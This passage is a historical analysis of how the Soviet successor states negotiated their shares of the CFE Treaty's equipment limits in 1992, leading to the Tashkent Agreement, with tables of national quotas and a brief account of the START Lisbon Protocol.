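While the United States was rejecting Russia's claim to be sole heir to the CFE Treaty, it was proposing nearly the same arrangement for START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START in July 1991 to cut long-range nuclear forces, but the Soviet Union dissolved before ratifying it. The Soviet missiles and bombers it covered were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In the National Security Archive talking points, the preferred solution is for Russia alone to become the party to START, while the other three promise to give up control of nuclear weapons over time.

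Washington wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, as James Baker explains in his memoirs. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and letting Ukraine inherit a nuclear quota would have undermined that limit, whereas no treaty limited how many countries could own tanks.

The three governments objected to being left out. Ukraine was especially insistent, but even Belarus, which cooperated readily on other nuclear matters, wanted to ratify START itself. They had leverage because they could refuse entry to American inspectors, according to Budjeryn (2022) in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, replied that a state planning to be nuclear-free had no place in a treaty about nuclear arsenals. The four foreign ministers met on 11 April but did not settle the matter.

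Baker then negotiated a compromise, mostly by telephone. The five governments signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992, eight days after the Tashkent Agreement. Article I makes Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan successors to the Soviet Union under START, with the same formal status. But Article V commits Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders promised to eliminate all nuclear arms on their territory within START's seven-year reduction period.

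START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Three of the four Soviet successors to the treaty, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, were to go down to zero, which left Russia as the only lasting holder of the Soviet allowance. The Tashkent Agreement had instead divided the Soviet tank allowance into permanent national quotas for eight states, including Ukraine and Belarus.

The compromise did not settle who owned the weapons in the meantime. Kozyrev said at Lisbon that Russia considered the other three states non-nuclear from the moment of signing. Ukraine answered that, as a Soviet successor, it had a legitimate right to the weapons and was giving them up voluntarily. Its parliament postponed a decision on the package that November, and START was still not in force when Bunn and Rhinelander published their study in 1993.

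## How the states bargained over the shares, January to May 1992

The eight states began bargaining over the Soviet quota in December 1991, a few weeks before other governments told them at the Brussels meeting to divide it. They reached agreement only in mid-May, after six rounds of talks. A major general and a lieutenant colonel on the Ukrainian armed forces' main staff published the most detailed account of the talks in Kyiv that June. They were arguing Ukraine's case and accused Moscow of selfishness. Russian and American accounts support much of their story, though some of the numbers differ.

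### Russia asks for two-thirds

Russia made its opening claim at the CIS meeting in Minsk on 16 January, when it proposed to take two-thirds of the Soviet Union's ground weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists page. The Ukrainian officers put Russia's claim for tanks at 8,800, which they give as 66.1 percent of the quota.

That percentage is correct only if the quota was 13,300 tanks, the treaty's limit for any single state. The Soviet Union had accepted 13,150 at Budapest, and 8,800 is 66.9 percent of that. The difference is small, but it suggests that the people dividing the quota did not always start from the same total. Under the Budapest figure, Russia's claim left 4,350 tanks for the other seven states together, which was less than Ukraine alone wanted.

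According to the officers, the claim caused sharp disagreement and helped unite the other delegations against Moscow. Russia then stopped arguing for a number and proposed a formula.

### The "generalized indicator"

The Russian formula used each state's area, population and length of frontiers. The average of these three measures, called the "generalized indicator", was the state's percentage of the quota. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*, writes that the Warsaw Pact countries had already used the same three measures to divide equipment between the Soviet Union and its allies.

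The table converts the indicator's percentages into tanks, using the total of 13,150, and lists them beside the numbers that Wilcox reports Russia and Ukraine proposed for the three largest states.

| State | Russian bid (tanks) | Russian indicator (percent) | Indicator in tanks | Ukrainian bid (tanks) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 8,800 | 54.1 | 7,114 | 5,888 |
| Ukraine | 2,800 | 21.8 | 2,867 | 4,800 |
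| Belarus | 1,125 | 6.6 | 868 | 2,000 |
| Azerbaijan | – | 4.3 | 565 | – |
| Georgia | – | 3.8 | 500 | – |
| Armenia | – | 2.8 | 368 | – |
| Moldova | – | 2.3 | 302 | – |
| Remainder | 425 | 4.3 | 565 | 462 |

The percentages add up to only 95.7. The missing 4.3 percent may have been for Kazakhstan, which took part in the talks and has some land west of the Urals, but the officers give no figure for it.

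The formula gave Russia 54.1 percent of the tank quota, about 1,700 tanks fewer than the 8,800 that Wilcox attributes to it. The Ukrainian officers' account fits the figures better. They say Russia first asked for two-thirds, met resistance, and then settled for the formula. This was a real concession, although the officers describe it as a manoeuvre.

As the bottom row shows, the specific bids from Russia and Ukraine would both have left fewer than 500 tanks for all the smaller states, or a little over 100 each for Azerbaijan, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova. Russia's own indicator would have given those four 1,735 in total. Ukraine complained of Russian selfishness, but its bid would have left the small states hardly more than Russia's.

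### The objection about Arctic land

None of the other delegations supported the indicator. The Ukrainian officers objected mainly that it gave Russia credit for land where nobody would station tanks. They listed the northern tundra, the northern Urals, the Arkhangelsk region, northern Karelia, and the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya and Franz Josef Land. The other republics were small and densely populated, so counting area put all of them at a disadvantage.

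Territory was only one of three measures, so the empty land had a smaller effect than the complaint implies. A hypothetical state with 80 percent of the land, 55 percent of the people and 30 percent of the frontier would have an indicator of 55. If the negotiators ignored half of its land as useless for tanks, it would have two-thirds of the remaining land, and its indicator would fall to about 51. A drop of that size would have reduced Russia's quota by more than 500 tanks. Russia would still have had about half of the Soviet quota, and more if the formula counted its Arctic coast as frontier and the negotiators kept that coast in the calculation.

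The officers argued more convincingly that Russia could not sensibly keep the tanks in the tundra and would put them in the central regions, close to Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states. The treaty's flank zone made this more likely, because much of the northern land belonged to the Leningrad military district and came under the zone's low ceiling. Counting the Arctic territory would have increased Russia's tank quota, but the treaty did not let Russia keep many tanks there.

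Ukraine worried about a large Russian advantage because Russian politicians periodically claimed Ukrainian territory, especially Crimea, and the two governments were quarrelling over the Black Sea Fleet. The officers wrote that the prospect of such an advantage caused "the most serious fears".

### Ukraine's answer

The Ukrainian delegation proposed what it called an "averaged criterion", with five parts:

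- how many weapons each state needed, comparing the strategic situation in November 1990 with the present one
- its needs in relation to its population and to the weapons of neighbouring countries in Eastern Europe and Asia
- the size of its population
- the treaty's regional limits for the central, flank and rear areas
- the requirements of its own plan for building its armed forces

The officers considered this more objective than the Russian method, but this is doubtful. Anyone can look up area, population and frontier length, whereas two of the Ukrainian measures depended on a judgement about what a state needed, and the last allowed a state to raise its share by planning a bigger army. Ukraine had been talking of an army of 450,000 the previous autumn.

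The officers also proposed a simpler principle alongside the five parts, that each republic should receive the same percentage of the quota as it had of the equipment when the treaty was signed. They thought this was natural if the CIS had any common strategic interests at all. Presumably they meant that Soviet planners had distributed the equipment to defend the whole union, so states with shared interests had no reason to move it. Yet they also wrote that the new states cared about national defence within their own frontiers, not those of the old military districts, which would make the Soviet distribution of tanks a poor guide to what each state needed.

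The officers calculated that Ukraine's share, averaged over the types of weapon, was 27.9 percent. That share of each category of the Soviet entitlement is 3,669 tanks, 5,580 armoured combat vehicles, 3,676 artillery pieces, 1,437 combat aircraft and about 419 attack helicopters.

The Russian indicator gave Ukraine 21.8 percent, so the two formulas differed by only about 800 tanks on Ukraine's share, while the two bids differed by 2,000. Ukraine's bid of 4,800 tanks was 36.5 percent of the quota, far above its own average criterion. That average also covered aircraft and helicopters, so Ukraine may have had a larger share of the tanks than of the other weapons. Alternatively, it may have bid high because Russia had.

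Ukraine applied the location principle selectively, and the principle it used in each case favoured it. Its defence ministry's newspaper claimed that Ukraine had the right to nationalise everything on its territory. For the navy, however, the newspaper argued that each republic should receive a share of the entire Soviet fleet, wherever the ships were, and put Ukraine's share at 18 percent (Rogov and colleagues).

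### What division by location would have meant for Russia

Dividing the quotas by where the equipment was located would have been very bad for Russia. Kortunov (1992), in *Strategic Relations Between the Former Soviet Republics*, estimated that Ukraine, Belarus and the three Baltic states together had 65 to 75 percent of the tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers in the European part of the former Soviet Union. Kortunov worked at Moscow's USA-Canada Institute and was writing for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank.

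If the states had divided the tank quota in those proportions, the equipment in Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states would have accounted for 8,500 to 9,900 tanks. Russia, Moldova and the three Caucasus republics would have shared the other 3,300 to 4,600. Even if Russia had taken all of these, it would have had at most about half of the 8,800 it asked for. It could have added the quota for the equipment on Baltic soil, which Moscow had promised to count as its own, but that was probably smaller than the share for Ukraine or Belarus.

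Kortunov's estimate is for April 1992, not November 1990, and units had moved in between. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian figure of 27.9 percent. If Ukraine had only that share of the ground equipment, Belarus and the Baltic states would have had more than Ukraine, which is very unlikely because Ukraine contained two whole military districts and most of a third. The two calculations probably count different things. The Ukrainian average includes aircraft and helicopters, and its total may include Soviet equipment in Germany and Poland, whereas Kortunov counted only ground weapons on former Soviet territory.

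Soviet planning caused the imbalance. Kortunov explains that during the CFE negotiations Moscow fought for the right to keep most of its forces as far west as it could, because it wanted to be able to project power into Europe and because the western regions had better bases and housing. Viktor Samsonov, chief of staff of the CIS joint forces, said that to build the first line of defence "we put everything into the border areas", meaning districts such as Kiev, the Carpathians and the Baltic (Rogov and colleagues). When the borders changed, most of this first line was outside Russia.

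### Russia's case for a larger share

Russia therefore had reasonable grounds for seeking a larger share. Kortunov wrote that, under a strict reading of the 1990 treaty, Ukraine could in theory keep far more equipment on its territory than Russia could keep west of the Urals. Russia was also a much larger country, with longer borders to defend.

Differences in quality widened the gap between the forces in Ukraine and those in Russia. The three Ukrainian districts had the best-trained and best-equipped troops of the former Soviet army. Almost all the divisions in Russia were second-line units with only 50 to 60 percent of their combat capacity. In Kortunov's account, a senior General Staff officer said, in effect, that the forces in Ukraine could defeat Russia within days.

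That claim is somewhat suspect. The General Staff had good reason to make Russia look weak while its colleagues were asking for more tanks. Many soldiers in the Ukrainian districts were Russians, who were unlikely to march on Moscow. Russia also had a reserve that no other republic had, the 16,400 tanks that the Soviet army had moved beyond the Urals, but the negotiators were dividing the European quota without taking the rest of the arsenal into account. Wilcox notes that a writer in the Russian army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* complained in March about a "veil of silence" over this equipment and over the tanks of the naval forces.

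The states also quarreled over the equipment being withdrawn from Germany. Russia could not absorb all of it and preferred to put some in the Baltic states temporarily. Ukraine wanted a portion.

Kortunov suggested instead that European Russia should have rough parity in troops and basic weapons with all the other European republics combined, which would have meant about 6,575 tanks. To make this safe for its neighbours, Russia would promise not to bring weapons from Asia into Europe without consulting them, and would keep no more forces along its western borders than they kept on their side. His rule explicitly addressed Ukraine's two main worries, the reserve in Asia and the concentration near the border, neither of which a national quota addressed.

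He also doubted that Ukraine and its neighbours could ever afford all the forces the treaty allowed them. If he was right, the states were bargaining over permission to keep tanks that some of them would have to scrap anyway. But an unused quota still has some value, because it lets a state build up its forces later without asking anyone.

### February and March

On 10 February Russia's foreign minister, Kozyrev, asked the leadership of the Russian parliament to begin ratifying the treaty. He argued that it would curb an arms race inside the CIS, which Wilcox reads as a reference to Ukraine's ambitious plans for its army. This gave Moscow a good reason to want the quotas divided in some way, because Ukraine had no limit without a division.

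The deputy chairman of the parliament's defence committee was less hopeful. He warned that Russia would have to "disarm almost completely" if Ukraine and Belarus got what they were asking for. This greatly exaggerated the effect of the tank bids, since the Ukrainian bid would have left Russia with 5,888 tanks, or 45 percent of the quota, though he may have been thinking of other categories or of earlier demands. He was right that the CIS states would have to settle the shares before Russia could ratify.

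They failed to do so at a summit in Minsk on 14 February. A week later the Brussels working group adopted a two-stage plan under which the former Soviet states would first divide the quota and then ratify the treaty. No successor state could therefore put off the hardest question, its share of the quota, until after ratification.

The CIS states gave the problem to a group of experts, most of them senior military officers. From February to April the group studied the structure of the forces, the treaty's ceilings and the cuts it required, and looked for a distribution that everyone could accept. The officers were unlikely to welcome the task, since in a poll that Rogov and colleagues cite, 67 percent of officers thought the Soviet armed forces should stay undivided.

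The officers of the old Soviet defence ministry, renamed the Main Command of the CIS forces, still hoped to save a joint army. National quotas would have mattered less if most units had stayed under joint command. But a republic building its own army needed its own tanks, and Ukraine, Moldova and Azerbaijan all refused in February to join the common general-purpose forces.

The argument about command affected the aircraft quota. At the end of December the Main Command had tried to keep control of the whole air force and air defence by classing them as "strategic forces". The agreement signed in Minsk on 14 February let each state say which units on its territory belonged in that class. Rogov and colleagues call this a major victory for Ukraine. The Main Command later agreed to give Ukraine three air armies, based at Kiev, Lvov and Odessa, so Ukraine was acquiring the planes while still negotiating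 how many it could keep.

The arrangement also made it unclear who was negotiating for Russia. Russia had no defence ministry until the spring, and the Main Command in Moscow dealt with the other republics, which suspected it of being a cover for Russian ambitions. Kortunov wrote that people in those republics saw the joint forces as merely "a euphemism for the Russian army". Rogov and colleagues, themselves Russian analysts, blamed their government for leaving defence policy to the old Soviet generals.

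A summit in Kyiv on 20 March produced many documents on joint defence but did not divide the quota. On the eve of the summit, Ukrainian president Leonid Kravchuk warned that without a turning point the CIS would be only a face-saving device. He also complained during these months that its members had not resolved a single major military question. After the summit, Yeltsin decided to create separate Russian armed forces. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint forces, admitted that the idea of a single army was "totally outdated".

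### The dispute moves to the Caucasus and Moldova

By the end of the fourth round, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had more or less agreed on their requests for the central region, which the Ukrainian officers credit to painstaking work by all three. The fifth and sixth rounds, in April and May, were mainly about the much smaller forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, and these states could not agree with Russia.

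Disagreement over a few hundred tanks held up the work of dividing 13,150 because of the limits on the flank zone. The Soviet Union had been allowed to keep only 1,850 tanks, 1,800 armoured combat vehicles and 2,775 artillery pieces in active units there, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Six states now had land in the zone. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia had taken over the Transcaucasus district. Ukraine had about two-thirds of the Odessa district and Moldova less than a third. Russia had the Leningrad and North Caucasus districts, at opposite ends of the country.

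Under Russia's indicator, the three Caucasus states and Moldova would have had 1,735 tanks. If they had kept all of them in active units, only 115 tanks in the flank allowance would have remained for Russia and Ukraine together. A formula for dividing the whole quota could produce an absurd result in one region, which may be why Russia's specific bid left the small states so much less than its formula did.

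General Leonid Ivashov of the CIS joint forces said that if Ukraine, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia had all received the tanks they wanted, Russia would have had none in the flank zone. The Russian army was unwilling to accept this, with wars under way just across Russia's southern border.

Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan. Both countries' leaders complained that the expert group had proposed too few tanks for them. Each country was also trying to take over the Soviet units on its territory, the 7th Army in Armenia and the 4th Army in Azerbaijan. Shaposhnikov urged them not to form armies until they had settled the conflict, because regular troops would turn it into a large-scale war. Both governments took this as an attempt to stop them from having armies at all.

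Armenia and Azerbaijan cared less about the size of their quotas than about how they compared with each other's. The Russian indicator gave Azerbaijan 4.3 percent and Armenia 2.8 percent, so Azerbaijan would have had about 50 percent more tanks than Armenia. Armenia could hardly have signed that, and any increase for Armenia would have led Azerbaijan to demand more. Only equal quotas would have been stable. After the signing, Shaposhnikov confirmed that parity between the forces in the conflict had been one of the aims. He wanted Georgia to have the same amount, although it was not a member of the CIS.

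Equal shares did not reflect area, population, frontiers or location, nor did they guarantee that the states would actually hold equal arms. Samsonov counted 305 attacks on military facilities in 1992, 265 of them in the Caucasus, and said the attackers had taken 7,500 weapons and 500 vehicles. Kortunov thought Russia's main interest in the region was to halt the transfer of arms, since the fighting might spread across its border. A low ceiling would have helped to limit these transfers only if somebody could enforce it.

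Moldova's government was fighting too, against separatists in the east of the country. It had also stayed out of the joint forces. The Ukrainian officers group it with the Caucasus states as one of the last to hold out against Russia, but do not say what it asked for.

### Pressure from outside

The other treaty members had been waiting since January for the successor states to agree on their shares. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NATO's governments could not ratify the treaty until the successors acknowledged their reduction liabilities. No successor could know its liability until it knew its share. The working group in Brussels met every month from January to May, and at each meeting the successors reported that they still had no agreement.

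As the deadlock continued, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Germany, France and other countries wrote to the presidents and parliaments in Moscow, Kyiv and the other capitals. According to the Ukrainian officers, the leaders' main argument was the treaty's schedule. Its members still wanted it in force by the Helsinki summit in early July, and foreign ministers would meet in Oslo before then to check that the conditions were in place. This left little time to sign an agreement on the shares and get it through eight parliaments.

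These messages carried some weight because the new states wanted Western aid, so each had reason not to be the one that blocked the treaty. The officers wrote that compliance with the treaty had become a condition for economic aid from the West, and that the new states could not get out of their crisis without it. A Chinese commentary that JPRS translated that summer mentions $24 billion in Western aid for Russia alone, though Congress had not yet approved the American part. The commentary doesn't connect that package with tank quotas. The only firm link was the smaller American fund for destroying weapons, which required a commitment to arms control agreements.

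In early April the Russian parliament made matters worse by voting against ratification. Yeltsin intervened and declared that Russia would accept all the Soviet Union's treaty obligations.

Later that month the American CFE negotiator, Lynn Hansen, who had replaced Woolsey in June 1991, took a small delegation to Minsk, Kyiv, Chisinau and Moscow. In Moscow he also met representatives of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Kazakhstan. Over ten days he became convinced that all the states wanted an agreement, but he found that the smaller ones distrusted Russia's tactics and attitudes. Hansen went to see the Russian first deputy foreign minister and told him that a deal was "there for the taking" if the Russians changed how they negotiated.

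The minister listened, but nothing happened for several weeks. This account comes from an American official history, which may overstate an American's role. The Ukrainian officers do not mention Hansen, but they agree with him about the main obstacle, and they too say the Russian delegation began by trying to bully the others. Wilcox, relying largely on Russian sources, also credits shuttle diplomacy by the American delegation in Vienna, alongside the meetings of the CIS and the working group.

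### Why Russia gave way

Western pressure explains when the states agreed better than it explains how they divided the quotas. Foreign governments wanted a division before July, but they cared little whether Russia had 6,000 tanks or 7,000, as long as the total was right and no state put too many on the flanks. To sign, Russia still had to accept fewer tanks than its own formula had given it.

The Federation of American Scientists page describes the Russian military's detailed staff work as essential to the agreement. Dividing the quotas required figures for five categories of equipment, and for ground equipment the figures had to separate active units from storage and respect the flank limits. Only the old General Staff had the data and the trained people to reconcile these figures, so the other states depended on its calculations even though they distrusted the army.

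The generals also came to see that agreeing to quotas would give away less than they had feared. A quota of 4,000 tanks allowed Ukraine to own up to that number, but it did not transfer any tanks from one army to another. Russian forces still controlled much of the former Soviet equipment and could decide what to hand over, and when. Wilcox, drawing on earlier histories of the treaty, regards this distinction as the argument that won over the military leadership. The distinction gave Russia more leverage over Georgia or Armenia than over Ukraine, which had already taken control of the army on its territory.

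Russia could more easily accept a smaller European share because it had a reserve beyond the Urals. In July the deputy defence minister, Valery Mironov, assured parliament that Russia could keep "powerful enough" reserves in the Urals and Siberia. His assurance was hardly in the spirit of the 1991 Soviet pledge not to build a strategic reserve there, but it probably reflected the ministry's reasoning in May.

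At the same summit, Yeltsin and the president of Kazakhstan also proposed a collective security treaty, under which the members would help one another against attack. Armenia was among the states that signed it in Tashkent on 15 May, so it gained Russia as an ally on the day it accepted the same tank quota as Azerbaijan. There is no evidence that Moscow offered the alliance in exchange for Armenia's agreement on the quota, though the alliance must have made equal numbers easier for Armenia to accept.

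The CIS defence chiefs met in Tashkent on 14 May but failed to agree on the distribution, so they referred the question to the heads of state and government. The leaders signed the agreement the next day, with Russia accepting slightly less than half of the tanks.

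## The shares signed at Tashkent on 15 May 1992

Under the Tashkent Agreement, Russia could keep 6,400 of the Soviet Union's 13,150 tanks, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova shared the remaining 870, and Kazakhstan received none.

The numbers are in a protocol to the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty*. It sets each state's entitlement in all five categories:

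| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 6,400 | 11,480 | 6,415 | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 2,600 | 1,615 | 260 | 80 |
| Armenia | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Azerbaijan | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Georgia | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
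| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 | 1,500 |

The protocol also splits the ground equipment between active units and storage. Here the active amount comes first and the stored amount second:

| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 4,975 + 1,425 | 10,525 + 955 | 5,105 + 1,310 |
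| Ukraine | 3,130 + 950 | 4,350 + 700 | 3,240 + 800 |
| Belarus | 1,525 + 275 | 2,175 + 425 | 1,375 + 240 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova together | 870 + 0 | 870 + 0 | 1,105 + 0 |
| All successor states | 10,500 + 2,650 | 17,920 + 2,080 | 10,825 + 2,350 |

The shares add up to the Soviet entitlement from Budapest in every category. The stored amounts also add up to what the Soviet government said in 1990 it would store. Article 2 of the agreement forbids the combined shares from exceeding the Budapest figures.

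These figures are well attested. They match a table that an American research institute compiled within a week of the signing, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. They also match the Romanian text from Moldova's foreign ministry, *Convenție privind principiile şi modul de îndeplinire a Tratatului* (Ministerul Afacerilor Externe, 1992).

The protocol also limits two kinds of armoured combat vehicle: infantry fighting vehicles and those with a tank-sized gun. The *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* allowed the Soviet Union 12,250 of the two kinds together, including at most 1,000 with a tank-sized gun. Those limits were about 61 percent and 5 percent of its 20,000 armoured vehicles.

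Every state with a quota received nearly the same percentages of its total. Russia could have 7,030 vehicles of the two kinds, including 574 heavily armed ones, and Ukraine 3,095, including 253. The figures for Belarus were 1,590 and 130, for each Caucasus state 135 and 11, and for Moldova 130 and 10. The negotiators probably bargained over the main quotas and left their staff to calculate these smaller figures in proportion.

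### Kazakhstan's zero

Kazakhstan took part in the division but was allotted no tanks. According to the treaty text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO 1993), the Soviet part of the area of application includes all territory west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. The river runs through western Kazakhstan, so the treaty covered only a small part of the country.

The protocol says Kazakhstan's quotas of zero apply "in the area of application". East of the Ural River, Kazakhstan could own as many tanks as it liked, as Russia could in Siberia, so the zeros were a minor restriction as long as it kept its army there. No account of the talks explains the zeros, but any quota for Kazakhstan would have come out of another state's share, and Kazakhstan could manage without one more easily than the others.

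If the missing 4.3 percent in Russia's "generalized indicator" was meant for Kazakhstan, the zero also freed about 565 tanks for the other states.

Kazakhstan's quota of zero kept its land west of the Ural River inside the treaty and stopped Kazakhstan itself from keeping treaty-limited equipment there. Leaving Kazakhstan out of the agreement would have been riskier, because that land would then have been outside the treaty's limits, as the Baltic states were.

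### Equal shares in the Caucasus

Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia received identical quotas in every category, including 11 heavily armed vehicles each, although Azerbaijan is nearly three times the size of Armenia.

The equal quotas for Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan were not proportional to territory. The Jamestown Foundation describes the old Transcaucasus military district as nearly half Georgian, a quarter Armenian and about a third Azerbaijani. Those fractions add up to more than one and wrongly make Georgia larger than Azerbaijan, but even they would not have produced equal quotas.

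The best-supported explanation is the one Marshal Shaposhnikov gave: parity between the two sides in the Nagorno-Karabakh war, with the same amount for Georgia.

Dividing the three states' 660 tanks equally, at 220 each, required only a small adjustment. Under the proportions of the Russian indicator, Azerbaijan would have received about 260, Georgia 230 and Armenia 170, so equal shares moved about 40 tanks from Azerbaijan and 10 from Georgia to Armenia. The cut in the region's total was much larger, since the indicator would have given the three states about 1,430 tanks.

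The three states still had identical ceilings, at least on paper, in the revised treaty of 1999, which is printed in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad (2001).

Moldova's quota was slightly smaller, with 210 tanks and half as many aircraft. Its representative signed on the condition that the second paragraph of Article 1 provide for the withdrawal of Russian army units from Moldova. This condition appears beside the signature in the copy from Ministerul Afacerilor Externe. In both the English and Romanian texts, the paragraph makes Russia responsible for forces in Germany and the Baltic states until they withdraw, but it does not cover forces in Moldova.

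### Dividing the flank ceiling

The southern states' quotas were so small because of the treaty's flank zone. Bulgaria and Romania lay entirely inside the zone, so the Soviet successors could have only the active tanks those two countries did not use. The group's ceiling was 4,700 active tanks. After Bulgaria's 1,475 and Romania's 1,375, 1,850 were left for the successors.

Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova also lay entirely inside the zone. They had no storage allowance, so all their tanks counted as active. Russia and Ukraine lay only partly inside it, and the protocol gives them separate flank limits. Russia could have 1,300 tanks in its part of the zone, with 700 in active units and 600 in storage. Ukraine could have 680, with 280 in active units and 400 in storage.

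The other two categories work the same way, as a table in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* confirms:

| Active units in the flank zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ceiling for the Eastern group | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| Bulgaria | 1,475 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Romania | 1,375 | 2,100 | 1,475 |
| Left for the Soviet successors | 1,850 | 1,800 | 2,775 |
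| Russia | 700 | 580 | 1,280 |
| Ukraine | 280 | 350 | 390 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 |
| Armenia | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| Azerbaijan | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| Georgia | 220 | 220 | 285 |
| Total for the six successors | 1,850 | 1,800 | 2,775 |

The six states' shares added up to the full allowance in every category, so one of them could get a larger share only if another state in the zone took a smaller one.

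Because the treaty limited active tanks in the flank zone, Russia could not transfer to Georgia any of its quota of 4,275 active tanks outside the flank districts. If Russia had given Georgia 50 tanks from its quota for the Moscow region, the eight national quotas would still have added up to 13,150, but the total for active tanks in the flank zone would have risen to 4,750, which the treaty did not allow. Another 50 tanks for Georgia would have had to come from Russia's flank quota of 700, Ukraine's of 280, or the quotas of one of the small states, Bulgaria or Romania.

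This made the southern quotas harder to negotiate than their size suggests. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova received 6.6 percent of the Soviet tank quota, but their 870 tanks took up 47 percent of the active flank allowance. They got almost exactly half of the 1,735 tanks that Russia's indicator would have given them.

The result was also awkward for Russia. It could have 700 active tanks in the Leningrad and North Caucasus districts combined, while the three small states across its southern border could have 660 between them. Russia's limit for armoured combat vehicles in the two districts was 580, lower than the three neighbours' combined 660. Ukraine had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It could keep 280 active tanks in its part of the old Odessa district, while Moldova, with less than half as much of the district, could keep 210.

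These limits restricted where Russia could put its tanks more than how many it could have in service. The Federation of American Scientists correctly puts Russia's active equipment in the flank zone at about 10 percent of its ground quota, but wrongly says that more than 85 percent had to go into storage. Russia could have 4,975 of its 6,400 tanks in active units, as long as most of them were outside the flank zone.

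In practice, "somewhere else" meant the middle of European Russia once the troops came home from Germany, Poland and the Baltic states. The final numbers eased the Ukrainian officers' worry about Russian tanks near their border, but could not remove it because of the flank ceiling.

### How the result compares with the formulas

Under the Russian indicator, Russia would have received about 7,110 tanks instead of 6,400, Ukraine 2,870 instead of 4,080, Belarus 870 instead of 1,800, the three Caucasus states together 1,430 instead of 660, and Moldova 300 instead of 210.

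Ukraine therefore received about 40 percent more tanks than it would have under the indicator, and Belarus more than twice as many. Together they gained roughly 2,145 tanks, only a third of which came from Russia's share. The rest came from the shares of the Caucasus states and Moldova, and from the 565 tanks left unassigned under the indicator on the Ukrainian officers' list. Relative to the formula, Russia gave up fewer tanks than the three Caucasus states did.

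Russia's signed number, however, is 2,400 below its own opening bid and only 512 above Ukraine's proposal for it. Ukraine's number is 720 below its own bid and 1,280 above Russia's offer. The four small southern states received about twice what either Russia's or Ukraine's bid had left for everyone else.

The shares varied a great deal from one category to another, so the tank shares alone do not represent the whole agreement well. The table shows each share as a percentage of the Soviet entitlement.

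| State | Russian indicator | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 54.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| Ukraine | 21.8 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 30.7 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
| Belarus | 6.6 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia | 10.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Moldova | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

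Ukraine received 31 percent of the tanks but only 21 percent of the aircraft. Its shares of aircraft and helicopters were almost exactly what the Russian indicator would have given it, while its shares of tanks and artillery exceeded the 27.9 percent set by its own "averaged criterion." Belarus also did better in ground equipment, where it received about twice its indicator, than in aircraft and helicopters, where it received less than its indicator.

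Ukraine's share averaged 26 percent across the five categories, closer to its own criterion than to Russia's formula. Russia could also claim success. Its five quotas add up to 28,635 of the 52,975 items in the Soviet entitlement, or 54.1 percent, the same figure as its indicator. This may be a coincidence, and the sum counts a fighter plane as equal to an armoured troop carrier. Still, judging by this total, Russia seems to have given up less than one would think from the tank quotas alone. It was allowed fewer tanks and guns than under its formula, but many more planes.

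The most plausible explanation for the large ground quotas of Ukraine and Belarus is that Soviet ground weapons were concentrated in the western republics. Together the two received 45 percent of the tank quota, far more than the 28 percent in the Russian indicator but well below what a division purely by location would probably have given them. Russia's formula therefore still seems to have influenced the result.

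Russia's share of the tanks was also close to Kortunov's proposal for rough parity between European Russia and the other European republics combined. Russia received 6,400 tanks and the other states 6,750. There is no evidence that the negotiators were following his proposal, and Russia received two-thirds of the aircraft rather than about half.

No account by the negotiators gives a reason for the difference in aircraft, but it may reflect the flank ceiling, which covers only ground equipment. Russia could base additional planes in the north or the Caucasus, where it could not have used a larger quota of active tanks.

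The Ukrainian objection to counting Arctic land was also weaker for planes. The officers wrote that it would be absurd to deploy tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery or army aviation (mainly helicopters) there, but they did not mention fighters or bombers. An air force has an obvious use for northern bases. The former Soviet command in Moscow had also tried hard to keep control of the air force, so Russia may have cared more about planes. But calling the result a deliberate exchange of Russian tanks for Ukrainian aircraft would go too far.

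### Naval forces and other equipment

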